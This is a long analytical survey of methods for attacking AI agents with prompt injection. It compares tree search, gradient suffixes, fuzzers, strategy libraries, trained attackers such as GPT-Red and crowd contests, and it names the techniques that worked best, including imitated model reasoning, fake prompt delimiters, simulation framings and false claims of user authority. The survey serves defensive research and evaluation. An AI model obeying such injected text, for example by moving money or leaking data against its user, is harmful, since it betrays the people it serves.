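Anay Mehrotra and colleagues introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) for jailbreaks, in *Tree of Attacks* (2023). It extends PAIR, a method in which one language model attacks another and refines its prompt after each reply. A single conversation can settle on a bad idea and spend the whole budget on it, so TAP follows many at once and drops those that are going badly. It uses three language models: an attacker that writes the prompts, the target, and a judge that scores the target's replies. Each round has four steps:

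1. The program copies every surviving conversation several times, and the attacker writes a different next prompt in each copy. This is the branching.
2. The program discards prompts that have drifted off the subject, which saves queries to the target.
3. It sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the judge scores the replies.
4. It keeps the best-scoring conversations, up to a fixed number, and discards the rest.

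AgentVigil also keeps a tree, but its nodes are templates, and the helper model that rewrites them is not shown the agent's responses. A TAP node is a conversation about a particular goal that includes the target's replies, so the attacker can adapt to them. TAP permanently discards the branches it prunes, but AgentVigil can return to a neglected template later. AgentVigil ends with a pool of reusable templates, whereas TAP in its ordinary form ends with a prompt for one case and starts afresh on the next.

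### TAP and a gradient method on 80 task pairs

David Hofer, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr adapted TAP to indirect injection in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Their attacker, GPT-5, starts with a catalogue of general injection strategies. After each attempt it sees a score, the agent's full reply and any tool calls. The attack is black-box because it doesn't need the model's weights, but the attacker learns far more than someone who plants a review and waits. The judge, GPT-5-mini, reads the agent's first response and rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the agent seems to intend the attacker's goal, so an attempt that falls short can still score well. The researchers left out TAP's off-topic check, which they found ineffective for injections. Each search began with three conversations and went five levels deep. At each level it wrote three new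 payloads from each survivor and kept at most eight, for a maximum of about a hundred payloads.

They compared TAP with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which needs full access to the model. GCG puts 15 tokens before the attacker's goal and 15 after it, then uses the model's gradients to find replacement tokens that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the goal. The result is the goal in plain English with gibberish on either side.

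The test set had 80 task pairs, which combined five user tasks with four attacker goals from each AgentDojo suite. The targets were GPT-5 and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Hofer and colleagues ran four separate searches for each case and tried each resulting payload six times. They compared single-task payloads, which target one known task pair, with universal payloads, which consist of a reusable opening and ending that fit around any goal. The search for universal payloads used 18 task pairs from three of the suites, and some of those pairs are also in the test set.

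| Method | ASR, Qwen3-4B | ASR, GPT-5 | GPT-5 task pairs broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% | about 14% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | 30% |
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | under 1% | not given here |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% | not given here |

GPT-5's weights were not available, so the GCG figures for GPT-5 are for payloads developed on the open models. Gemma3-4B resisted GCG better than Qwen, but it was also worse at ordinary tasks, which may explain much of its resistance. TAP has no Gemma result because the available software could not serve that model with tool calls.

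The table doesn't show that TAP beats hand-written attacks, because its baselines were the bare goal and the goal surrounded by random characters. The bare goal succeeded in about 25% of Slack cases and 20% of banking cases, and almost never in the other two suites. The comparison left out AgentDojo's strongest template, the message in the user's name. The GCG figures are also a weaker benchmark than they seem. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's suggestions with random tokens on two suites, the success rate was about 33%, compared with 25% for the gradient version, which suggests the gradients added little at this budget.

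Even the TAP result on Qwen is weak evidence about branching and pruning. A generic claim of authority often worked there on the first attempt, after one or two payloads, so the 44.6% partly measures how good GPT-5's opening guesses are. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the attacker lowered the single-task rate on Qwen to 36.6% and the universal rate from 45.2% to 10.7%, so the choice of attacking model can matter more than the design of the search. Attacking models also sometimes refuse the task, in some cases by writing a well-formed payload that warns the target it is reading a malicious injection.

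### One payload for one task, or for all of them

VeriGrey's results suggest, as one would expect, that a search does better when it knows the exact user task and environment. In Hofer and colleagues' study, though, universal payloads had almost the same average ASR as single-task payloads and broke about twice as many pairs on GPT-5, roughly 24 of the 80 against 11. The single-task successes were concentrated in a few pairs that broke repeatedly. Universal search also took less time overall, because a run of about 2.4 hours served every pair, while single-task search took about 0.6 hours for each of the 80 pairs.

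The researchers suggest that searching over many tasks at once helps the program avoid dead ends, which is plausible because each candidate is scored on 18 cases instead of one. The result means that tailoring a payload to the task isn't always worth the extra searches. It doesn't directly contradict VeriGrey, because the targets and budgets were different and the GPT-5 rates are so low.

How well universal payloads transferred to new tasks depended on the target model. Hofer and colleagues kept the travel suite out of the search. On Qwen, the universal TAP payloads lost little effectiveness in that suite. On GPT-5, they kept working on new combinations of tasks within the three suites used in the search, but never succeeded in the travel suite. Successful payloads also looked different on GPT-5. Orders to override the user mostly failed, while the payloads that worked either resembled the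 document the agent expected to find or presented the attacker's action as something the user's task required. VeriGrey prompts its rewriting model to produce similar text.

The researchers tested transfer between models only for GCG. For 20 task pairs, they ran payloads that had worked on Qwen3-4B unchanged on seven other models. On Qwen3-4B, the single-task payloads succeeded 61.3% of the time and the universal ones 47.5%. The rates were between 22% and 36% on three larger Qwen models, below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 1.9% and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's abstract states more broadly that attacks developed on small open models don't transfer to frontier models. But the evidence covers only gibberish strings tuned to one model's weights, and TAP's readable English might transfer better or worse.

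### How far to trust the judge

AgentDojo's own checks determined every success rate in the study, so errors by the language-model judge could not inflate them, but those errors could still mislead the search. On Qwen3-4B the judge recognised every attack that worked, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful had worked, and its overall accuracy was 53.1%. These figures imply that it marked about 98% of all attacks as successful and caught fewer than one failure in 25. On GPT-5 its accuracy was 85.9%, largely because most attacks failed and it recognised the failures, but only 29.4% of the attacks it marked as successful had worked.

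Hofer and colleagues call this a conservative bias, but it has the opposite effect on a program that stops as soon as the average score passes a threshold, because the search ends early on payloads that don't work. Selection may be part of the problem. If the sample consisted of the payloads on which searches ended, most would be ones the judge had rated highly. Another part is that the judge reads only the first response and rates intent, while success depends on the whole run. An agent may say it will send the money and then enter the wrong account. The researchers conclude that a better-calibrated judge could make the attack substantially stronger, which seems right. The search could also have used AgentDojo's check to decide when to stop, and the judge only to rank the failures.

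### Fuzzing inside a browser

Simulated workplaces leave out much of what a browser agent reads, such as hidden page elements, scripts and metadata. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) describes a fuzzer that runs in the browser itself. It has 248 hand-written page templates in 12 categories. For each test, it opens a template, or a language model's variation of one, in a new tab and starts the AI assistant on the page. It then gives the language model the outcomes of the last five attempts, with details such as the assistant's replies and network requests, and prompts it for a better variant. About 30% of attempts are random exploration, and the rest build on pages that have worked well.

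The most useful part of the design is its success check. Each page contains a link or button that the assistant has no reason to touch, and the fuzzer records a success only if the assistant activates it. The check needs no judge and makes false alarms very unlikely, but it would miss other kinds of harm, such as an assistant putting a false warning into its summary.

Cohen's abstract reports that the best AI browsers and extensions failed in 58–74% of cases by the tenth round. The body of the paper presents those numbers as an illustrative projection and describes the test agent as an in-house simulation. Its comparison of attacking models, in which two Llama models succeeded 5 and 8 times in 100 and a stronger unnamed model 15 times, also uses illustrative data. The paper therefore describes a tool but reports no measured result for any real browser and no comparison with its own hand-written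 templates run alone.

### A library that outlasts the search

TAP and VeriGrey both discard what they learn when they move to the next case. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is why searches do worse than attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which carry lessons between cases. Their system, PIMiner, keeps written notes.

The notes form a library of strategy files. Each file describes one way of constructing an injection, the models and tasks it suits, examples that worked, and the conditions under which it failed. For a new case, a router (a language model that reads summaries of the files) picks the three most promising. An attacking model then makes up to ten attempts, using the chosen files, its earlier attempts on this case, and a digest of results from earlier cases in the same batch. After the batch, another model sorts the successes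 by mechanism, adds them to existing files or starts new ones, and uses the failures to narrow the claims about where a strategy works.

Wang, Yin and colleagues built the library from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and a set of 41 cases from the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. They used 20 cases from each against four models, making at most 1,600 attempts in all. Querying those models cost about $20, not counting the subscription for the attacking model, Claude Opus 4.7. They then froze the library and tested it on other cases. With ten attempts per case, the attacks succeeded on 86.7% of 30 AgentDojo cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53.3% against GPT-5.1, neither of which had been used to build the library. Against Claude Opus 4.5, they succeeded on one of the 30.

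The comparison with other attacks on AgentDojo looks like this:

| Target | Best fixed template | PISmith, a trained attacker | PIMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20% | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 38% | 53% |

PIMiner and PISmith had ten attempts per case, but the table reports no repeated attempts for the templates, so it doesn't isolate the value of PIMiner's method. Wang, Yin and colleagues also took the figures for the other attacks from the PISmith paper instead of rerunning those attacks. With 30 test cases, a rate near 50% has a margin of about 18 points either way, and the gap on GPT-5-nano falls within it. GPT-5-nano is also the only one of the three targets that was used to build PIMiner's library.

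A cleaner test held the number of attempts fixed at ten. The researchers gave the library to PAIR, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks against GPT-4o-mini, and its success rate on the 21 held-back contest cases rose from 14% to 52%, or from about three cases to eleven. The sample is small, but the large increase suggests that the notes help a model that had no part in writing them.

PIMiner started with an empty library, so in one sense it depends less on human templates than the fuzzers do. But a model like Opus 4.7 was very likely trained on a lot of text about prompt injection, and Wang, Yin and colleagues say the strategies derive from kinds of attack already in the public literature. The library ended with seven distinct strategies, two of which produced about 80% of the successful examples.

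### Training the attacker before the test

PIMiner changes only what the attacking model reads, whereas training changes the model itself, so that it writes better injections without notes or a long search. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, train an attacker with a signal that resembles VeriGrey's. For each attacker goal, they write a reference list of the tool calls that would achieve it. A payload's score is the share of that list the agent completes, in order, before it stops. If the goal takes four calls and the agent makes the first three, the score is 0.75.

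Zhu and Yang's score differs from VeriGrey's signal when an agent does something new but useless to the attacker. If the attacker wanted money and a payload made the agent open the calendar for the first time, VeriGrey would keep the payload, while Zhu and Yang's score would stay at zero. But their method needs someone to work out the path in advance, and it gives no credit to an agent that reaches the goal by another route.

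Zhu and Yang's program, TrajRed, starts from hand-written templates and has a language model write ten variants of each for every training pair of user task and attacker goal. It runs all the variants, then trains the model to prefer those that got further, giving more weight to larger differences. Against Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo's Slack suite, TrajRed succeeded in 77.1% of tests, compared with 58.3% for the best competing automatic method. The Slack test set has only 16 pairs, and because the data is split by pair, a test case can combine a user task and an attacker goal that the model has already seen separately in training. The result therefore shows less about new tasks than a test on a held-out suite would.

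Attackers trained by reinforcement learning usually get a simpler reward. The model writes an injection, the target agent runs, and training reinforces the kinds of writing that succeeded. AutoInject, by Xin Chen, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, learns short strings to add to an injection, and Hofer and colleagues report that it achieved high success rates on AgentDojo across several frontier models. PISmith takes the same general approach, with changes that make training more stable. Both make most of their queries to the target before the test. Wang, Yin and colleagues, four of whom also wrote PISmith, estimate that such training usually takes tens of thousands of queries. They also say that these attackers often do poorly against a model they did not train on, so a tester may have to repeat the training for each new target. Chen and colleagues designed AutoInject's strings to transfer, so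 this weakness may not apply equally to every trained attacker. A search has to query the target for each new case, while a trained attacker can write its first payload without doing so. ASR@10 counts ten attempts per case for both methods but leaves out the queries used in training.

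## The case for attacks written by people

A search that rewrites human templates tends to keep their techniques, so people who favour human red-teaming argue that new techniques have to come from people. In their view, a program only explores variations on what people had already thought of when its seeds were collected.

They also argue that people produce more varied attacks. A search sends all its attempts through the same attacking model, so the attempts tend to share that model's habits and fail for the same reasons. Contestants differ much more from one another. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on the company's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* divides the work similarly, with people finding diverse issues and attacks and automation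 producing examples at larger scale.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that people, helped by software, have usually found the best attacks in computer security, except where an attack reduces to a simple search such as fuzzing or guessing passwords. With image classifiers, however, algorithms that needed little compute were far more reliable attackers than any person, and researchers expected the same of language models. Nasr and colleagues think that was a mistake, because small changes in wording have large, unpredictable effects that an algorithm struggles to follow, and human experts were still regularly beating the automated attacks.

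### The 2025 contest

The fullest evidence on what a crowd can do against agents comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool. Dziemian and colleagues ran it on Gray Swan's platform in late 2025 and published the results in March 2026. An earlier contest on the same platform was larger but covered harmful agent behaviour in general. It drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and 62,000 succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025).

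In 18 of the later contest's 41 scenarios the agent calls tools, in 15 it works on code, and in 8 it operates a computer through screenshots. Each scenario stops a conversation partway through and gives the contestant one slot to fill, such as the body of an email or a comment in a file. The contestant can read the conversation so far and knows which harmful action the attack must cause. That action is close to the agent's job. For example, the contestant must get an assistant that is sorting email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it.

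In most scenarios an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as hiding the attack from the user. Contestants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. They chose among 13 models, which were listed under random aliases so that contestants didn't know whose model they were attacking.

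After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so about 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Contestants made 585 attempts each on average, but the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity, or roughly 4,800 attempts each. The other 414 made about 80 each.

Contestants broke every model at least once. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% against Kimi K2. Anthropic's three models were much harder to attack, with success rates of 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded more often in tool-calling scenarios (4.8%) than in computer use (3.1%) or coding (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder because they came from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training.

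The crowd did much better when measured by the number of scenarios broken. Excluding four pilot scenarios, it broke all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 of the 37 on Opus 4.5, where it made 12,000 attempts. Successes on each model also rose roughly in a straight line with attempts, so contestants had not run out of working attacks when the contest closed. This is limited evidence that they kept inventing new attacks, because deduplication removed only identical text, and reusing a working template across scenarios also produces a straight line.

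### Attacks that broke the strongest models

Dziemian and colleagues then took 2,679 of the successful attacks, at most nine for each model-scenario pair, and replayed them against all the models. Of these, 53% succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally broken.

| Model the attacks broke in the contest | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
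|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | not given here | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | above 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Part of the pattern probably has another cause. Contestants could perfect an attack on an easy model and then try it on a hard one, so some of the 44 attacks that broke Opus may have come from the models they later "transferred" to. The researchers accept that this may have inflated the transfer rates. But it can't explain why the attacks on Qwen failed against Opus. That failure agrees with Hofer and colleagues' finding that machine-made gibberish developed on a weak model seldom works on a strong one. For someone building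 a fixed corpus, the few dozen attacks that broke the hardest target are more useful than hundreds that broke an easy one.

To find out what the attacks had in common, the researchers had language models label every attempt, then reduced the labels to 27 strategies, about four per attempt. Text that imitates the model's own reasoning succeeded most often, at 4.3%. Telling the model to stop thinking critically succeeded 4.1% of the time. Promises or threats succeeded 4.0% of the time, as did fake markers that seem to close one part of the prompt and open another. Emotional appeals did worst, at 1.6%. But 24 of the 27 strategies had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, so the choice of strategy explains little about who succeeded.

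Individual attacks mattered more than general strategies. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for near-identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five groups. The largest has 63 attacks built on one template, which presents the whole conversation as a simulation with a control panel. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Simulation and fiction attacks had an average success rate of 3.7%, so one contestant had far more success with a middling strategy than others did. Four of the five groups each came from a single person.

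This partly supports the case for attacks written by people. The contest produced attacks of unusual reach, but a few individuals wrote them, and the size of the crowd seems to have mattered mainly because nobody knew beforehand who they would be. A developer that already knew them could have hired a small team instead.

Contests also don't go out of date the way a fixed corpus does. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls them particularly useful for models that have become robust to known attacks. An adaptive search could serve the same purpose if it were as good at finding new attacks, which a direct comparison has to test.

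### People and a search on the same defences

Nasr and colleagues used several methods to attack 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The published attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero. For the defences they tested on AgentDojo, they compared an automated search with a contest in which people wrote the attacks.

The search is evolutionary, with a language model producing the mutations. In each round, the program picks some promising past attempts from a database and gives them, with feedback, to a model that writes a new candidate. The program runs the candidate against the defended agent. A second model, the critic, gives it a numerical score and written comments, and the program updates the database. This is closer to TAP than to AgentVigil, because the writing model receives feedback on why an attempt failed.

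The contest had more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed an injection into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. A working attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens the participant had used, which rewarded short attacks.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the contestants together succeeded in 100%. Contestants also beat all 40 challenges. Nasr and colleagues conclude that automated methods cannot yet be relied on to expose every vulnerability.

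However, the 100% is a figure for the whole crowd. If each of 500 people independently had only a 1% chance of breaking a given scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The crowd can therefore score 100% even if each person is much worse than the search. The figure is an ASR@k with a very large k, where each attempt may come from a different person. It matters to a developer who wants to know whether an attack exists, since real attackers are also numerous, but it doesn't show whether a person or a program makes better use of the same number of attempts.

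The gap also depends on the choice of scenarios, because the search was weaker than the crowd on some of them but did not fail in general. In the paper's main evaluation, the same search succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the AgentDojo defences. It succeeded 96% of the time against a model trained to resist injections, for which the developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. Its lowest success rate was 71%, against PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text. Contestants produced 123 successful injections under the strictest filtering setting.

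A program can apparently invent an attack suited to an unfamiliar defence, not just vary existing ones, if it has the information a human expert would look up first. Against a defence called MELON, an automated search reached an attack success rate of 76% with no information about how the defence worked. When the researchers gave the model that wrote the attacks full knowledge of the MELON paper and implementation, it quickly found a new approach, and the rate rose to 95%.

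### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

The strongest reply to the case for attacks written by people came in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

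The training method is self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents learn at the same time. Each round runs as follows:

1. The program draws an ordinary agent task from OpenAI's existing training material, along with a model to defend it.
2. It chooses one place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a web page or an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking a password.
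3. The attacker writes a draft and tests it on the defender through a tool. It often sees the defender's whole run, the probabilities of its words and the comments of judging models, and it revises the draft as often as its budget allows.
4. The attacker submits one final attack. If the attack breaks the rules, for instance by changing something an outsider couldn't reach, it earns nothing.
5. The program plants the final attack and lets the defender finish. The attacker earns a reward if its goal comes about, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task. Both then learn from the result.

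As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. To check whether this made the attacker stronger, Wallace and colleagues tested later versions of it against earlier and later defenders, and these did better than earlier ones against nearly all of them. An attacker that trained alone did well against its own opponent but worse against others.

GPT-Red therefore combines training with a search at test time. A separate test of the search used an untrained attacker, which had to write messages that got a model to break its higher-ranking instructions. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it revised its attack after each reply than when it made independent attempts.

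GPT-Red also attacked a live target, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This is good evidence that its attacks carry over from a simulation to a working system, but it is a single case and no person attempted the same goals.

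### What 84% against 13% compares

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the contest's scenarios and human red-teamers on 13%. The test targeted GPT-5.1 and ran on an "internal mirror", OpenAI's own copy of the arena. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

The human figure is hard to match to the contest's own data. It can't be the share of attempts that succeeded, because no model in the contest exceeded 8.5%. It can't easily be the share of scenarios that contestants broke either. Dziemian and colleagues' collection contains 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine for any scenario, so contestants must have broken at least 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. The true share may be higher, because GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves and may have faced fewer scenarios.

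Wallace and colleagues report an average attack success rate, and say they took the contest's dataset, removed the human attack from each environment and had the models write a new one. The 13% may therefore be the success rate of the collected human attacks, many of them written for other models, when OpenAI replayed them on GPT-5.1. If so, the comparison is between a static test and an adaptive attack, and the earlier CAISI experiment showed how large that difference can be even when people write both. This is an inference, and OpenAI's announcement describes the people as having attacked GPT-5.1. A change in the set-up could also have lowered their score. For example, the contest ran GPT-5.1 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

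GPT-5.5, without special training or access to the target, wrote one attack per scenario and did about as well as the people. Contestants could test and revise their attacks on the target, which should have given them a large advantage. The tie would also be much less surprising if the human figure represents an average collected attack rather than the crowd's best.

The two sides also had different opportunities:

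- **Effort on the target.** GPT-5.1 drew fewer attempts than any other model in the contest. Several other models began to fall faster only after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, when contestants found strategies they could reuse, and Dziemian and colleagues name GPT-5.1 as the one model that didn't get that many.
- **Knowledge of the target.** Contestants saw an alias. GPT-Red had trained against several models from the same developer, up to GPT-5.5, and its attacks tend to work better on older members of the family.
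- **Skill and pay.** The people were whoever signed up, competing for a pool worth about $86 per head, and most of them made few attempts. They were not a panel of OpenAI's best professional testers.

OpenAI built the attacker, the copy of the arena and the target, and it keeps GPT-Red internal, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since it presents GPT-Red as the way to make its later models safer.

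Even with these reservations, the result is a serious problem for the view that people remain ahead. GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios it had not trained on. In the same test it clearly beat GPT-5.5, which had the same access to the target, so the conditions were much more nearly equal than in the comparison with people. Each model also attempted ten separate data-theft tasks in three runs. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the hard ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. So the training works, and a developer can apply the trained attacker to a new scenario at once, whereas a contest takes weeks. But the evidence doesn't support "84 to 13" as a measure of how far machines have overtaken people. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not universally better than human red-teamers, who may find kinds of attack or scenarios that it misses.

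### Two sources that feed each other

The comparison also treats human and generated attacks as separate, although their sources overlap. The fuzzers start from human templates, and contestants use models too. In an interview that Gray Swan published, one contestant said he had asked Claude to write a successful jailbreak of more than 4,000 words. A successful attack counted as human may therefore have been written by a model from a person's idea.

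The best-known invention credited to GPT-Red can't serve as an example of an attack that only a machine, or only a person, would have found. An early version of the model wrote text resembling the target's private reasoning, which the target mistook for its own. OpenAI calls this a novel class of attack, and Wallace and colleagues say that it was independently novel when they found it, though another research group discovered it at about the same time. It also has the highest success rate of any strategy in the public contest, where it appears in 13,878 attempts from late 2025. Gray Swan gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models, so OpenAI had access to human examples at some point. This doesn't show that GPT-Red copied the idea, and the label in the contest data may cover cruder versions of it.

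Attacks written by people may become scarcer. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than tricking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The company's follow-up contest, which opened in October 2026, offers $300,000, more than seven times the prize pool of the contest that supplied the human attacks in OpenAI's comparison.

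## The case for counting techniques, not successes

Supporters of search and of human red-teaming both count successes, and Damianakis and Psounis object that a single technique can earn a high score. Suppose a corpus breaks 800 of AgentDojo's 949 task pairs, and every payload in it claims the user's authority. A developer who runs it learns a lot about how the agent handles false claims of authority, but nothing about how it handles imitated error messages, role-play or instructions in another language. If the developer then trains the agent on those payloads, the agent may learn only to recognise that pattern. Rerunning the corpus would show a large improvement, although the agent would be no better at resisting other techniques.

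### The weakest technique decides

An attacker needs only one technique that works. Let R(c) be the share of task pairs on which the target survives the strongest possible attacks that use only techniques of class c. A test's result is the smallest R(c) among the classes it covers, so covering more classes can only lower the result or leave it unchanged. If an agent survives 90% of pairs against false authority, 85% against encoded text and 40% against imitated system messages, a test that leaves out the imitated messages gives 85% instead of 40%.

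Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test which suggests that even a good search, free to try anything, can miss the class of attack a model is weak against. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, text that imitates a turn in the conversation. The general search had therefore not got the most out of that technique. This is good evidence that search overlooks weaknesses, but weaker evidence for breadth, since the attacker did better by concentrating on one technique.

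They also cite an experiment in which researchers added attacks from a trained attacker to a model's training data. Those attacks clustered on two templates. After the training, the success rate of a different family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The effect is small and comes from one experiment, but a developer would have expected the extra training to help.

### A list sorted by how the text is built

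Counting techniques requires a rule for when two attacks are different. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) propose PIAtlas, a list that sorts injections by how the attacker builds the text, regardless of what the attacker wants, how the text reaches the model, or whether a person or a program wrote it.

The list is based on a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction it finds. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against its other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in light of the situation, and chooses a form of reply. An attacker can interfere with each of these steps without changing the request, so the list has six classes.

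| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself | cancelling earlier instructions | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | the apparent source | imitating a system notice or tool result | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | how readable the text is to a filter | encoding, or another language | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | claiming authority or urgency | 7 | 32 |
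| Scenario framing | the situation | a role to play or a fictional world | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | the form of the reply | forbidding a refusal | 3 | 18 |

A technique is one way of making the change, and a sub-technique is a recognisable form of it. The published list has 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. AutoPI's developers added a sub-technique for meaningless strings, so their version has 132.

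A payload can belong to several classes. For example, one AgentDojo payload sits inside a tag that makes it look like a notice to the model (structural spoofing), claims to come from the user (social engineering), and adds a step to the user's task (instruction manipulation).

Damianakis and Psounis checked the six classes against 44 earlier schemes, which contain 1,488 categories in total. About half of those categories concern how the text is built, and all of these fitted into the six classes. But the same two people devised the classes and sorted the categories into them. They also accept that a different number of classes could make sense, for example if social engineering were merged with scenario framing.

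They also conjecture that working injections lie in separate regions, one for each technique, and that small rewordings rarely move an injection from one region to another. This would explain why a search that only rewrites stays close to its starting template. To test part of the idea, they turned 4,663 templates into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and grouped them automatically without labels. Within a benchmark, two templates with the same set of techniques landed in the same group 98% of the time, against 39% for other pairs. Across benchmarks, templates with the same techniques almost never landed together (0.3% of pairs, against 15% for random pairs). The groups therefore reflect each benchmark's wording as well as its techniques, and the conjecture remains open.

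### How few classes the benchmarks use

The templates came from PICorpus, a collection of 444,498 attack instructions that Damianakis and Psounis assembled from twenty public datasets. A language model labelled 8,663 of them by class and technique. The first author labelled a sample of 300 without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets agreed closely. The F1 score, which falls with both missed and false labels, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. The table gives the share of templates in each class.

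| Class | All benchmarks | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 94% | 20% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 8% | 0% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 89% | 0% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 0% | 1% | 12% |

The agent benchmarks that researchers usually test defences on cover between two and four of the six classes, counting a class only if it includes at least 5% of a benchmark's templates. None of them has a template that uses scenario framing. AgentDojo reaches four classes only because three of its 36 labelled templates (8%) use obfuscation. A defence that does well on these benchmarks has been tested against a narrow set of attacks.

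In the LLMail-Inject contest, people attacked a simulated email assistant and revised their attacks to get past its defences. They used obfuscation and structural spoofing far more than the benchmarks do, and Damianakis and Psounis conclude that benchmarks under-sample the techniques adaptive attackers prefer. But only about 2% of the contest submissions they collected succeeded, so the usage figures mostly reflect what people tried. Contestants also used scenario framing less than the benchmarks do, so the contest does not support the recommendation to include more of it.

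### AutoPI's sweep through the list

AutoPI turns the list into a search. It attacks one task pair at a time and normally stops at the first success. In its fullest form it works as follows:

1. It tries a fixed starting template unchanged. On AgentDojo this is the message in the user's name.
2. It goes through all 132 sub-techniques. For each one, a language model called the generator reads the definition, usually with an example, along with the user's task and the attacker's goal, and writes one short line that uses that sub-technique.
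3. If a line fails, a judge model reads a condensed record of the run and names the kind of failure, for instance that the agent treated the line as data. The judge doesn't propose a remedy.
4. The generator uses that diagnosis to write up to three new versions of the failed line, all within the same sub-technique.

This comes to at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per pair. The generator also sees the document around the slot, so it can match its style. In one Slack pair, the user wanted a summary of an article and the attacker wanted the agent to send a colleague a phishing link. A line imitating an error message succeeded on the seventh attempt.

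AutoPI can also skip the list and use its attempts to rewrite the starting template. Damianakis and Psounis tested both strategies, so we can compare breadth and success within one program. Qwen3.6-35B was the main target and also the generator and judge. The attacker knows the user's task, as in AgentVigil, and also reads the agent's tool calls and visible replies.

### An attacker rewarded only for success

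The strongest rival in the comparison is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, started from a problem with this kind of training. The attacking model writes a group of K payloads for the same case, and the training compares those that worked with those that failed. If all of them fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing. When each payload has a chance s of success, the probability that a group is useful is

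1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ.

If each payload has a 20% chance of success, 83% of groups of eight are useful, but fewer than 1% are if the chance is one in a thousand. The untrained attacker never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra, so training directly on either model made no progress.

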